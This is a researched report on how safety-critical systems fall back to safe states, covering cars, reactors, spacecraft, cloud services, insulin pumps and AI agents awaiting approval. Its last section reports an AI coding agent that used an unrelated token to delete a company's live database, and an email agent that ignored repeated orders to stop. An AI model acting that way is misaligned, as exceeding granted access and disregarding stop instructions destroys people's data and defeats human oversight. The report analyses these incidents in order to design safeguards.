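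Under the proposal summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for lost contact. Drones would automatically detect other cooperating aircraft and yield to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Companies could also provide data services to keep drones apart. But a drone that receives its traffic information only over the failed link can't detect when it must yield, so at least some of the collision-avoidance equipment has to work on board.

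Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position are harder to deal with. Under the proposal, they would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, and the FAA reopened public comment on that provision in January 2026. A pilot may struggle to see a small drone in time, let alone recognize that it has lost its link and is about to turn for home.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports another objection, that the proposal would effectively rule out manual piloting. Instead, a flight coordinator would give high-level commands to an automated system. Operators would then be less able to take over and fly the drone to safety when the automation fails but the link still works. In the proposal's favour, a drone that already flies itself loses less when contact ends.

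Public US data don't show how often small drones lose their link. Part 107 requires an accident report for a serious injury or for more than $500 of damage to other property, so operators don't have to report a drone that loses its link and returns home safely. The proposed Part 108 would require operators to report loss of control or communication, along with unplanned landings. Those reports would let the FAA compare lost links that ended safely with those that didn't.

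### The ten-second handover

Cars have an advantage over aircraft because they can stop. When an automated car can't continue its trip, it seeks a stable, stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. How low the risk can be depends on where the car can still get to. A parking bay is better than the hard shoulder, which is usually better than a live lane. But reaching a better place takes more driving, which can also cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

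If somebody is in the driver's seat, the car can ask that person to take over first. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads while the driver attends to something else. The sequence is:

1. The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving.
2. It makes the warning more insistent after at most 4 seconds.
3. If the driver hasn't responded, it may start an automatic stop no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request.
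4. It brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second every second, and turns on its hazard lights.

After a severe failure it may start the stop immediately. The regulation originally applied up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130. The higher speed uses much more road:

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Shortest normal braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
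| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The automation must therefore be able to drive at least another half a kilometre after it requests help. If it gave up control at the moment of the request, nobody would be driving for those 10 seconds.

Most drivers take over sooner than that. A 2019 analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. But many of those experiments involved an urgent hazard, which makes people hurry. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a motorway simulator with no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for people watching the road and 6.1 for people reading, and the slowest took almost 26. Some of them may have taken their time because nothing was wrong. Even so, a designer can't count on every driver responding within 10 seconds, which is a good reason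 to have an automatic stop.

Timing drivers only until they touch the wheel also underestimates how long they take to regain steady control. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver can therefore satisfy the car's request within 3 seconds and still be driving badly half a minute later. The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is available, through signs such as eye and head movements, but a driver who is awake may still not know that a lorry is alongside.

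The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for a vote in 2026, also covers vehicles without a driver, so its rules can't rely on this handover. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

### Remote advice and the Austin school bus

In a driverless car, the nearest equivalent is remote assistance. The car can stop without a connection, but the connection matters more when the car has stopped safely and can't determine whether to continue.

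Since July 2026, California law has required a driverless car company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving a message from an emergency official. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to leave. The instruction also can't indicate whether the road in front of the car is clear.

All seven companies that answered Senator Markey claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that a school-bus incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this claim.

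NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 AM, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

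The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle in the lane next to the Waymo passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or published what the agent could see.

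The car correctly stopped, registered its uncertainty and requested help. It could have stayed there safely until the bus left, but the agent's answer led it to commit a traffic violation.

It isn't surprising that the car failed to reject the answer. A car can overrule an agent who tells it to drive into a pedestrian it has clearly detected. But this car had requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had no firm observation to check the answer against. The car's ability to veto an answer therefore offered the least protection on the question it needed help with.

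The wording may have made things worse. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. Only the second is a reason to drive past a school bus. The car had asked for a fact and treated the reply as permission to go. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would remove much of this ambiguity at the cost of a few seconds. (The NTSB doesn't say whether the agent had such an option.)

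### Two ways to leave a stop wrongly

Waymo's cars had already been failing to wait for school buses without any agent's mistake. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the cars have a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus drove on because their software assessed that they might be in its way.

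Waymo's cars were meant to stop for school buses and also to avoid blocking them, but these two rules could conflict. Waymo changed its software so that stopping takes priority while the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. It installed the update between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The filing lists 12 citations related to the problem and no collisions.

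The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by late November and asked Waymo to stop running at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the highway safety regulator NHTSA (Topka, 2025). Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The incident on East Oltorf Street came about two months after the update, and the district reported another incident two days later.

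On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair to 2,895 cars was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

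That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people seeing the cars. It would be more useful to know how many times Waymo's cars met a bus with active signals and how often they remained stopped. By the same statistical rule as for machines that act on silence, about 3,000 such encounters without a violation would give 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below one in 1,000. Any later software change affecting this behaviour would weaken that result.

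### What should release a car from its stop?

The rule for leaving a safe state needs as much care as the rule for entering it, because the state protects people only while it lasts. In Austin, one person ended it with a single word. Spacecraft engineers, by contrast, diagnose a fault before they end safe mode, and a train that has tripped under the European Train Control System can't move until its driver has followed a set procedure.

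A better rule would require positive evidence that the reason for the stop has gone. For a school bus, this could mean detecting that the stop arms have folded and the lights have gone out, or that the bus has driven away. Failing to detect an active signal shouldn't count, because glare or a passing lorry can hide one. Other drivers' behaviour shouldn't count either, since the four vehicles that passed the Austin bus before the agent answered were all breaking the same law.

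Requiring both the agent and the car to confirm would help if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a fleet asks agents about 50 buses with active signals each day, and agents wrongly answer "No" once in 100 times. Agents would then wrongly release a car every two days on average. If the car also had to confirm that the signals were off, and got this wrong once in 50 times, both would be wrong once in 5,000 requests, or every 100 days. But the agent and the car may be relying on the same dirty camera, and then the second check adds much less. A view from another camera, or a signal sent by the bus itself, would be better evidence than having both check the same image.

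The permission should also be narrow and expire quickly. An agent who approves passing a parked bus is judging the scene in a particular image, so the approval should lapse if the bus's lights start flashing before the car moves. The car has to keep checking the condition that made the permission valid, because a stop arm can swing out within a second and a time limit alone wouldn't be enough.

These requirements would make cars wait longer, sometimes for no reason. Waiting does little harm at a school bus, because the bus normally drives off and the law requires everyone to wait anyway. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, hundreds of cars waiting for equally strong evidence could block a city. The evidence a car needs before it moves should therefore depend on the risks of both moving and staying.

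Koopman also asks when a company should stop operating its whole fleet after its cars have repeatedly broken a safety rule, and what it should have to prove before it resumes. In Austin, Waymo made that decision itself, using its own data. With a narrower suspension, limited to school hours or to streets with buses on them, the company would have lost some trips while it showed that the repair worked. The school district had asked for little more than this limited suspension.

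## When is the predefined safe state itself dangerous?

A driverless car that waits too long behind a school bus delays its passengers by a few minutes, but other defaults have destroyed equipment and injured people. Official reports on a nuclear accident, a lost Mars orbiter, a robotaxi crash and a cloud outage each describe a protective response that made the situation worse, for a different reason in each case.

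### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: a default chosen for another hazard

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had two isolation condensers to remove that heat. In an isolation condenser, steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of cold water, turns back into water and returns to the reactor by gravity. The condenser needs no pump, but its valves must be open. Each condenser had four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) and two outside.

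Both condensers started automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. Together they would have cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. According to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, the operators therefore shut one down and ran the other intermittently by opening and closing one valve on its return pipe. Then the tsunami flooded the plant's power panels and batteries.

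According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a control circuit was supposed to close all four valves if a condenser pipe broke, since a broken pipe could let radioactive steam escape. The circuit ran on battery power, and its fail-safe logic treated a loss of that power as a broken pipe. When the batteries failed, the circuit signaled the valves to close, although the pipes were probably intact and the reactor urgently needed cooling.

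The valves could close only while their motors had power, and closing took 20 to 30 seconds. The valves outside the containment ran on a separate battery supply, and those inside ran on alternating current. The control circuit apparently lost power first, and the alternating current lasted long enough for the inside valves to close most of the way. Nobody has been able to inspect the inside valves, but the Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimates that they closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. Operators could reopen the outside valves once they had some battery power, but they could not reach the inside valves or move them without alternating current.

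The control room had also lost its instruments, so the operators did not know whether the valves were open and at first assumed the condenser was working. When some battery power returned at about 18:00, indicator lights showed that the two outside valves were closed. The operators opened them at 18:18, heard steam and saw a plume, and told the site's emergency centre that the condenser was working. Seven minutes later they closed the return valve again, for reasons that remain unclear, and did not tell the centre. By 18:30 they were convinced the condenser had failed. The emergency centre did not fully understand this until 23:50.

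Computer simulations suggest that the water fell below the top of the fuel between about 17:15 and 17:45, before the indicator lights came back on. The operators had no way to check the valves until the lights returned, so the damage had probably begun before they could find out that the default needed correcting.

Unit 2 lost power in the same flood, but its operators had just restarted a different cooling system. That system's valves stayed open when the power failed, and it ran for almost three days without anyone controlling it. The emergency centre at first believed that Unit 2 was in more serious trouble than Unit 1.

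Closing the valves is a reasonable response to a broken pipe, but the circuit gave the same signal when it lost power. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the circuit loses power once in 1,000. Ten out of eleven closing signals would then come from a power failure, which is when a reactor is most likely to depend on a condenser that needs no pump.

Leaving the valves as they were would not have fully solved the problem either. The operators were opening and closing the return valve by hand, so the condenser would have kept working only if the power had failed while that valve was open. If an earthquake both broke a pipe and cut the power, open valves would let steam escape through the break.

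### Mars Global Surveyor: a default nobody had checked against the current state

NASA lost the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the loss began when engineers updated the direction in which the antenna should point in an emergency and entered it in two redundant control systems with slightly different precision. The mismatch was too small to matter, but it showed up in a later readout of the memory. In June 2006 engineers tried to correct it and wrote the new data to the wrong memory addresses. This error removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the emergency pointing direction.

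Neither error caused trouble for five months. On 2 November a routine command drove one solar panel against its mechanical stop. The onboard software classified the panel as stuck and put the craft into contingency mode, a form of safe mode, in an unusual orientation that left one battery facing the Sun. When that battery overheated, the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging the battery. The other battery could not supply the craft alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

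This safe state lasted about 12 hours, and the next scheduled contact was two hours away, so controllers might have had time to intervene. But the corrupted data pointed the antenna away from Earth, and controllers received no usable signal. Radio-science equipment on the ground had recorded a faint signal, but the team didn't discover it until the following week.

When NASA published the findings, it acknowledged that the software that put the craft into its default state did not check whether the new orientation would overheat anything. The review board also concluded that the team should have checked periodically that the stored settings still suited the craft's condition. Such checks were feasible, since a memory readout had already exposed a much smaller discrepancy. The board noted that NASA had cut staff and budgets during the mission's extensions, but it found no direct evidence that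 the cuts caused the loss.

### The Cruise crash: a wrong classification of the state

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

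An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), found that the car's software had lost accurate track of the woman's position and classified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore began a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not count the spot as a suitable place to stop. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped for good only after one wheel had turned differently from the others and the software treated this as a fault in the car.

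Cruise told regulators that the car's response to a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed in place. Cruise had therefore tried to fit the default to the situation, but the response failed because the information it relied on was wrong. The recall covered software on 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

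In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. A 30-second hold would have given them more than 20 seconds to look at the scene. The car would also need a rule against moving without their consent, so that it stayed put if nobody answered. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating, which supports waiting.

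Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars pull over so quickly, though he offers no direct evidence. He also points out that, despite the name, nobody has to show that the risk in a minimal risk condition is as low as possible.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Criticism of stranded cars has since become more serious. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency said such scenes are not rare exceptions and asked developers to present their solutions at meetings that month.

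In its letter, NHTSA gave no counts and did not separate cars that had stopped in their default state from cars that were driving badly. The letter is therefore evidence that driverless cars obstruct emergency crews, but it does not show how often a safe-state stop is the reason. The San Francisco blackout is a clearer example, because some Waymo cars stopped to wait for confirmation and the company's cars delayed an ambulance.

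A designer who considers only the people around a stopped car will miss the harm to a patient, perhaps a mile away, whose ambulance it delays. The harm also grows the longer the car stays stopped. A stop in a live lane that may inconvenience a few drivers for ten seconds may delay a fire engine if it lasts ten minutes.

It is hard to fix the Cruise design just by telling every car to stay where it is. After a collision, the car should not move until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. But a car that has only lost its connection should usually move out of the way when an ambulance comes up behind it. If a disconnected car has been in a collision and an ambulance comes up behind it, a person may have to go to the car.

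### Google Cloud: a check that cost more broken than absent

In June 2025 a fault in one program, Service Control, disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. Service Control checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata, a company whose checkout and payments were affected, reproduced Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

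On 29 May Google added a new quota check, releasing it region by region to limit any damage. But the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived, and none did during the release. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control kept crashing and restarting in every region.

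Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 they had switched off the faulty check everywhere. Most regions then began to recover. In one of the largest, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, much as the servers did in the AWS outage later that year. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page was also down, so the company's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud.

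A quota check stops customers from using more than their share. Going without it for a few hours would probably have harmed Google much less than refusing legitimate requests did. Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so it can still serve requests when one check fails.

Whether this is wise depends on the check. Let *f* be the share of requests that a working check would refuse, *h* the harm from letting one of those through, and *b* the loss from blocking a legitimate request. When the check breaks, failing open is better if

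*f·h* < (1 − *f*)·*b*

If one request in 1,000 deserves refusal, the check should fail open as long as allowing that request does less harm than blocking the other 999. A customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does much less harm than that, but a stranger who reads a hospital's patient records may do far more, so a check on who may read the records should fail closed. Google did not specify which of Service Control's checks would fail open.

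The estimate of *f* also has to allow for what people do once they discover that the check is off. A quota also protects services from overload, so if its check fails open during a surge in demand, the services could fail too.

### Attackers who want the system to stop

Engineers calculate false-trip rates on the assumption that faults happen by chance, but an attacker can choose the moment, repeat the trigger and keep the system in its safe state for longer than its designers expected. In August 2023, somebody stopped about 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal, a sequence of three radio tones. The same summer, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In both cases, the attackers triggered a stop that the safety system was designed to make, so they did not have to defeat it.

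The safe state can also be easier to attack than normal operation. The Aerospace Corporation's *Robust Fault Management* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of spacecraft threats and defences, warns that safe mode may accept commands that the craft would normally reject, and that many of the craft's protections may be off. For example, a safe mode might bypass encryption, presumably to help engineers regain control when the encryption has failed. But an attacker who can trigger safe mode, for instance with false sensor data or by bringing another craft close, may then be able to send commands.

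The Polish stop signal carried no proof of who had sent it, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could stop a train. The lack of authentication also let a railway worker who saw an obstruction stop every train nearby without exchanging keys or passwords. If the signal required authentication, a lost key could prevent a genuine emergency stop.

A reasonable compromise is to make the safe state easy to enter and hard to exploit. A spacecraft can keep its encryption on in safe mode and store a spare set of keys for emergencies. A railway can accept an unauthenticated stop command but require an authenticated message before trains move again. An attacker can still cause disruption by triggering stops repeatedly, so the stopped state has to remain tolerable even if this continues all day.

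### An insulin pump with a staged default

Dividing a default into stages, each suited to a longer absence of information, can make it less dangerous. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time, so a pump can't just switch off when something goes wrong. Too little insulin lets blood sugar rise, and too much can lower it until the person loses consciousness. In a closed-loop pump, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and the pump adjusts the insulin automatically.

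Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes what the MiniMed 770G pump does when it can't rely on that loop:

1. **Automatic control.** The pump adjusts insulin according to the sensor.
2. **Safe Basal.** If no sensor data arrive for more than 5 minutes, the pump delivers insulin at a constant rate. It calculates the rate from the wearer's past deliveries and ignores current sensor values.
3. **Manual Mode.** If the problem lasts another 90 minutes, automatic control ends. The pump goes on delivering a rate programmed in advance, and the wearer has to manage the rest.

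According to Medtronic, as well as when data are missing, the pump enters Safe Basal if it has delivered insulin at the minimum rate for two and a half hours or the maximum rate for four, if the sensor seems to read too low, or if a blood test differs from the sensor reading by 35 per cent or more. These rules cover a sensor that sends wrong data on time, which a simple watchdog would miss.

Made-up figures show why the pump uses past deliveries. Suppose that the wearer usually needs 1 unit an hour and that each unit lowers blood sugar by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The pump has just been delivering 3 units an hour to correct a high reading when the sensor fails. The table gives the eventual effect of 90 minutes under three possible defaults, compared with the right dose:

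| Wearer's actual need | Stop insulin | Keep the last rate (3 units an hour) | Use the usual rate (1 unit an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units an hour, after exercise | 30 higher | 195 lower | 45 lower |
| 1 unit an hour, as usual | 75 higher | 150 lower | No change |
| 1.6 units an hour, during illness | 120 higher | 105 lower | 45 higher |

Keeping the last rate is the most dangerous choice, because the pump would continue a temporary correction long after the wearer needed it. The usual rate is never wrong by more than 45 in this example. After exercise, though, stopping the insulin would be better than the usual rate, because it would cause only a small rise, which is less dangerous than a fall.

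The example can also be used to check the time limit. A reading below 70 mg/dL generally counts as low. If the wearer starts at 120 after exercise, 90 minutes at the usual rate would bring her to 75, just above that threshold. Four hours would deliver 2.4 units too many, enough to lower her blood sugar by 120, and she would be in serious danger unless she noticed and ate something. These figures can't be used to set a patient's limit, because real insulin acts over several hours and the body counteracts falling blood sugar. They do show that the error grows with every hour without a reading.

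On the newer MiniMed 780G, automatic control may stop after four hours of delivery based on past doses, according to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*. This adds less risk over a 90-minute limit than it seems to, because in Manual Mode the pump also delivers a preset rate without responding to the sensor. Switching to Manual Mode sooner therefore doesn't by itself prevent low blood sugar. It helps by alerting the wearer that she must test her blood and take over. A longer limit gives her more time to restore automatic control, and fewer interruptions if she is asleep.

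By default, the 770G pump alerts the wearer when it needs a blood test. If she sleeps through the alert, the pump still delivers insulin, so the last stage doesn't depend on an immediate response. No stage helps if the tube carrying the insulin is blocked.

### Testing the fallback

The 770G also enters Safe Basal for up to 90 minutes whenever the wearer changes the sensor. The fallback therefore runs regularly, as air brake valves do at every normal stop. Most fallbacks run only in an emergency, so a fault in one can stay hidden until then, as happened on Mars Global Surveyor.

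If hidden faults arise at a rate of *λ* a year and engineers test every *τ* years, a fault stays hidden for *τ*/2 on average. The chance that the fallback is broken when someone needs it is then roughly

*λτ* ÷ 2

If a hidden fault occurs once every ten years, yearly tests leave a 5 per cent chance that one is present when the safe state is needed. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. The formula assumes that the test finds every fault and causes none. The second assumption may not hold if the test writes to memory, which is much riskier than reading it back. The fatal error on Mars Global Surveyor came from an attempt to tidy up its memory.

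A test also has to reproduce the conditions in which the fallback will run. At Fukushima, if engineers had cut only the battery supply to the condenser's control circuit during a maintenance shutdown, they would have seen the circuit work as designed. To discover the danger, they would have had to ask what else would stop working in a power failure. The plant's emergency procedures assumed that instruments and controls would work, and according to the National Research Council, the operators had no training for losing them all.

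For software, Google promised to keep new features of critical programs off by default and to spread data gradually enough to detect problems. A direct test would feed Service Control blank or damaged policies and confirm that requests still get through. Some defaults can't be tested realistically. Engineers can't rehearse the Cruise crash with a real pedestrian, so they have to use dummies and simulations, which include only the situations somebody thought of.

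### Why not add a default for every situation?

Designers could respond to each accident by adding a rule. The condenser's valves could close when a pipe breaks but stay in position when the power fails, and a car could stay stopped after a collision but move for an ambulance. The objection is that each added rule makes the system harder to verify and gives it another chance to choose wrongly.

The number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no condition that affects a car's response, so ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations. By the statistical rule used earlier, showing that the failure rate for one combination is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless trials. Testing every combination separately would take about 3 million. Engineers can reduce this number by proving that some conditions don't affect each other, but emergencies often create the combinations they least expected. Code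 for rare cases also runs least often. Google's faulty code had been in place for two weeks before anything triggered it.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't justify a single default for everything. The condenser's rule was simple and still cut off the cooling. A designer should add a branch when the wrong default would do serious harm and the system can reliably tell which situation it is in. A voltage sensor could have detected the loss of power in the condenser's control circuit, a much easier task than detecting a person underneath a car.

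The insulin pump's stages are easier to verify for the same reason. Once data stop arriving, the pump only has to measure the time since the last reading, and the stages follow in a fixed order. Cruise's software had to work out what the car had hit and where the person was, immediately after a crash that had disrupted its tracking. In a staged default for a car, the car could first hold its position, then request help, and move only after someone had checked around and under it. The car would still need a separate rule for ambulances, and somebody would have to test the two rules together.

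## How do these methods carry over to AI agents that need approval?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It might read a company's files, change its code and write to its database, asking for a person's approval only before certain actions. Stopping the agent is easy, because a program has no momentum and can wait for months. It is harder to make sure the agent leaves everything it was working on in a safe condition.

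An agent can take hundreds of steps between human checks. Some of its actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, become permanent within seconds. Stopping partway through a task can also be worse than finishing it or never starting it. If an agent takes $500 out of one account and stops before paying it into another, the money is missing from both.

### A database migration whose approver doesn't reply

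Suppose an agent has to split the full names of a shop's 10 million customers from one database column into two new ones. It copies the names in 1,000 batches of 10,000, which takes about 33 minutes at 2 seconds per batch. The last step permanently deletes the old column. It needs approval from an engineer, who has gone home for the weekend.

Each batch is a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. If the agent has to stop, its designer can choose among four defaults:

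| Default | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at once | The agent stops in the middle of a batch | The open transaction can lock those rows, so customers can't change their details |
| Finish the current transaction | The agent stops within 2 seconds, between batches | The transaction may itself be the dangerous step |
| Roll back | The agent removes everything it has added | Customers' recent changes may be lost, and nobody can unsend an email |
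| Revoke credentials | The agent loses access to the database | It can't clean up, and a connection that is already open may keep working |

For this migration, the best default is to finish the current batch and keep both the old and new columns. The shop's software can go on using the old column all weekend, though keeping both columns takes up some disk space.

That state exists only because the agent copied the names. If it had overwritten the old column, a stop after 400 batches would have left 4 million names in the new format and 6 million in the old one, and neither version of the shop's software could have read them all. The designer therefore has to create the safe state by putting the irreversible step last. The agent should ask for approval between transactions, so that nothing stays locked while it waits.

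Some tasks can't keep the old version alongside the new. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing long tasks into small transactions, each paired with a second transaction that compensates for it. If a travel agent's program books a flight and then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, so compensation doesn't always restore the original position.

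Waiting can also make the engineer's answer out of date. If customers change 200 names a day and the software records the changes only in the old column, about 500 of the new entries are wrong by Monday morning. If she approves the deletion based on Friday's report, the shop loses those changes. The agent should compare the columns again in the same transaction that deletes the old one, and stop if they differ.

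### What agent products do when nobody answers

The documentation for four products shows that they handle unanswered approval requests differently. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* covers a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* covers an agent that runs commands on its owner's computer. Agno's *Timeout* and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* are instructions for developers building their own agents.

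| Product | If nobody answers | Can silence count as a yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The agent stays paused indefinitely, or the program can exit and resume later | Only if the developer programs it that way |
| OpenClaw | If it can't reach an approver, it refuses the command | Yes, if the owner changes the default |
| Agno | It waits indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit, and then approves, skips the step or cancels the task | Yes, if the developer chooses "approve" |
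| Cloudflare | It waits up to the developer's limit, for months if necessary, and the sample code then raises an error and escalates to a manager | Only if the developer's code carries on regardless |

None of the four approves by default. Agno recommends automatic approval when the output is low-risk and delay would be harmful, and cancellation when proceeding without review would be unacceptable. This advice fits the decision rule for acting on silence. But in Agno's first example, an agent drafts an email, the draft counts as approved after five minutes, and the next step sends it, which may or may not be low-risk, depending on the email.

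Agno also checks the deadline only when another program resumes the task, so an application that resumes its tasks once a day could send the "five-minute" email a day late. Developers should test what happens when a reviewer's refusal arrives after the deadline.

Leaving out a check for time-outs can turn a consent rule into a veto rule. Cloudflare's code for handling a time-out is written on the assumption that the wait ends with an empty result, and it stops the task if it finds one. The basic expense-claim example on the same page has no such check. If a time-out does return an empty result, that example would process a claim that nobody had approved.

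Waiting times vary at least as much as the defaults do. A sample for Microsoft's Agent Framework, described in *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), allows five seconds per request and at most five attempts, or about 25 seconds in all. Cloudflare's expense claim can wait seven days. AWS warns against approval steps with no time limit or escalation, because the agent stalls whenever its reviewers are away.

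An indefinite wait prevents the action for now but leaves the request open. If somebody clicks "approve" three weeks later, the agent carries out a three-week-old plan, much as the Alaska Airlines crew followed an instruction meant for an earlier flight. OpenClaw partly guards against this by storing the exact command and folder with the request, and it tries to identify the file the command will run. If that file changes after the approval, OpenClaw refuses to run it.

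### Two deletions in 2026

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, described how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was working on a test system when its credentials failed. It looked for other credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live data and the recent backups. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

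No approver could have reacted in nine seconds, so a faster stop button wouldn't have helped. Railway's delay is a better remedy because it keeps the deletion reversible for a while, whatever the agent does and even if no one is watching.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had more time to intervene but could not stop her agent from her phone. In February 2026 she asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and told it not to act without her approval. Her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait for approval. The agent began clearing the inbox. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and ended the program.

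Her approval rule and her orders to stop existed only as text in the model's working memory. A mail server that required separate confirmation for every deletion would have enforced the rule even after it was gone from the agent's memory. The stop control should also bypass the model, just as a train's brake pipe works independently of the driver's engine controls.

### Authorization decay

Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses, but it permitted any operation on the account and stayed valid after that job ended. This is one form of authorization decay, in which a permission stops matching the task it was granted for.

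A permission can also end too soon. If the agent in the migration example has a 30-minute credential, it loses access after 900 of the 1,000 batches and can't finish or clean up. That does little harm while the old column is intact. If the agent were overwriting the column, the lapse would leave the data in a mix of two formats that the shop's software couldn't read.

As with a lease on a crane, the agent should start a batch only if it can finish before its credential expires, and it can renew the credential between batches. Designers can also provide a second, longer-lasting credential that allows only clean-up.

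Credentials that expire sooner reduce the risk from forgotten tokens, but they don't establish whether a particular action is still allowed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should check this each time an agent uses a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the task. Even then, the permission can change after the check but before the action takes effect.

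### Checking permission when the effect becomes permanent

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes closing that gap with commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change permanent, such as the database, checks the permission in the same indivisible step as the change. In the migration example, it would delete the old column only if all of these conditions held at that moment:

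- **Grant.** The engineer's approval still stands.
- **Premises.** The facts she relied on are still true, for instance that the old and new names match.
- **Dependencies.** Earlier steps, such as a backup, have finished.
- **Binding.** She approved deleting this column in this database, and not merely "a deletion".
- **Eligibility.** Nobody has cancelled this run of the task.

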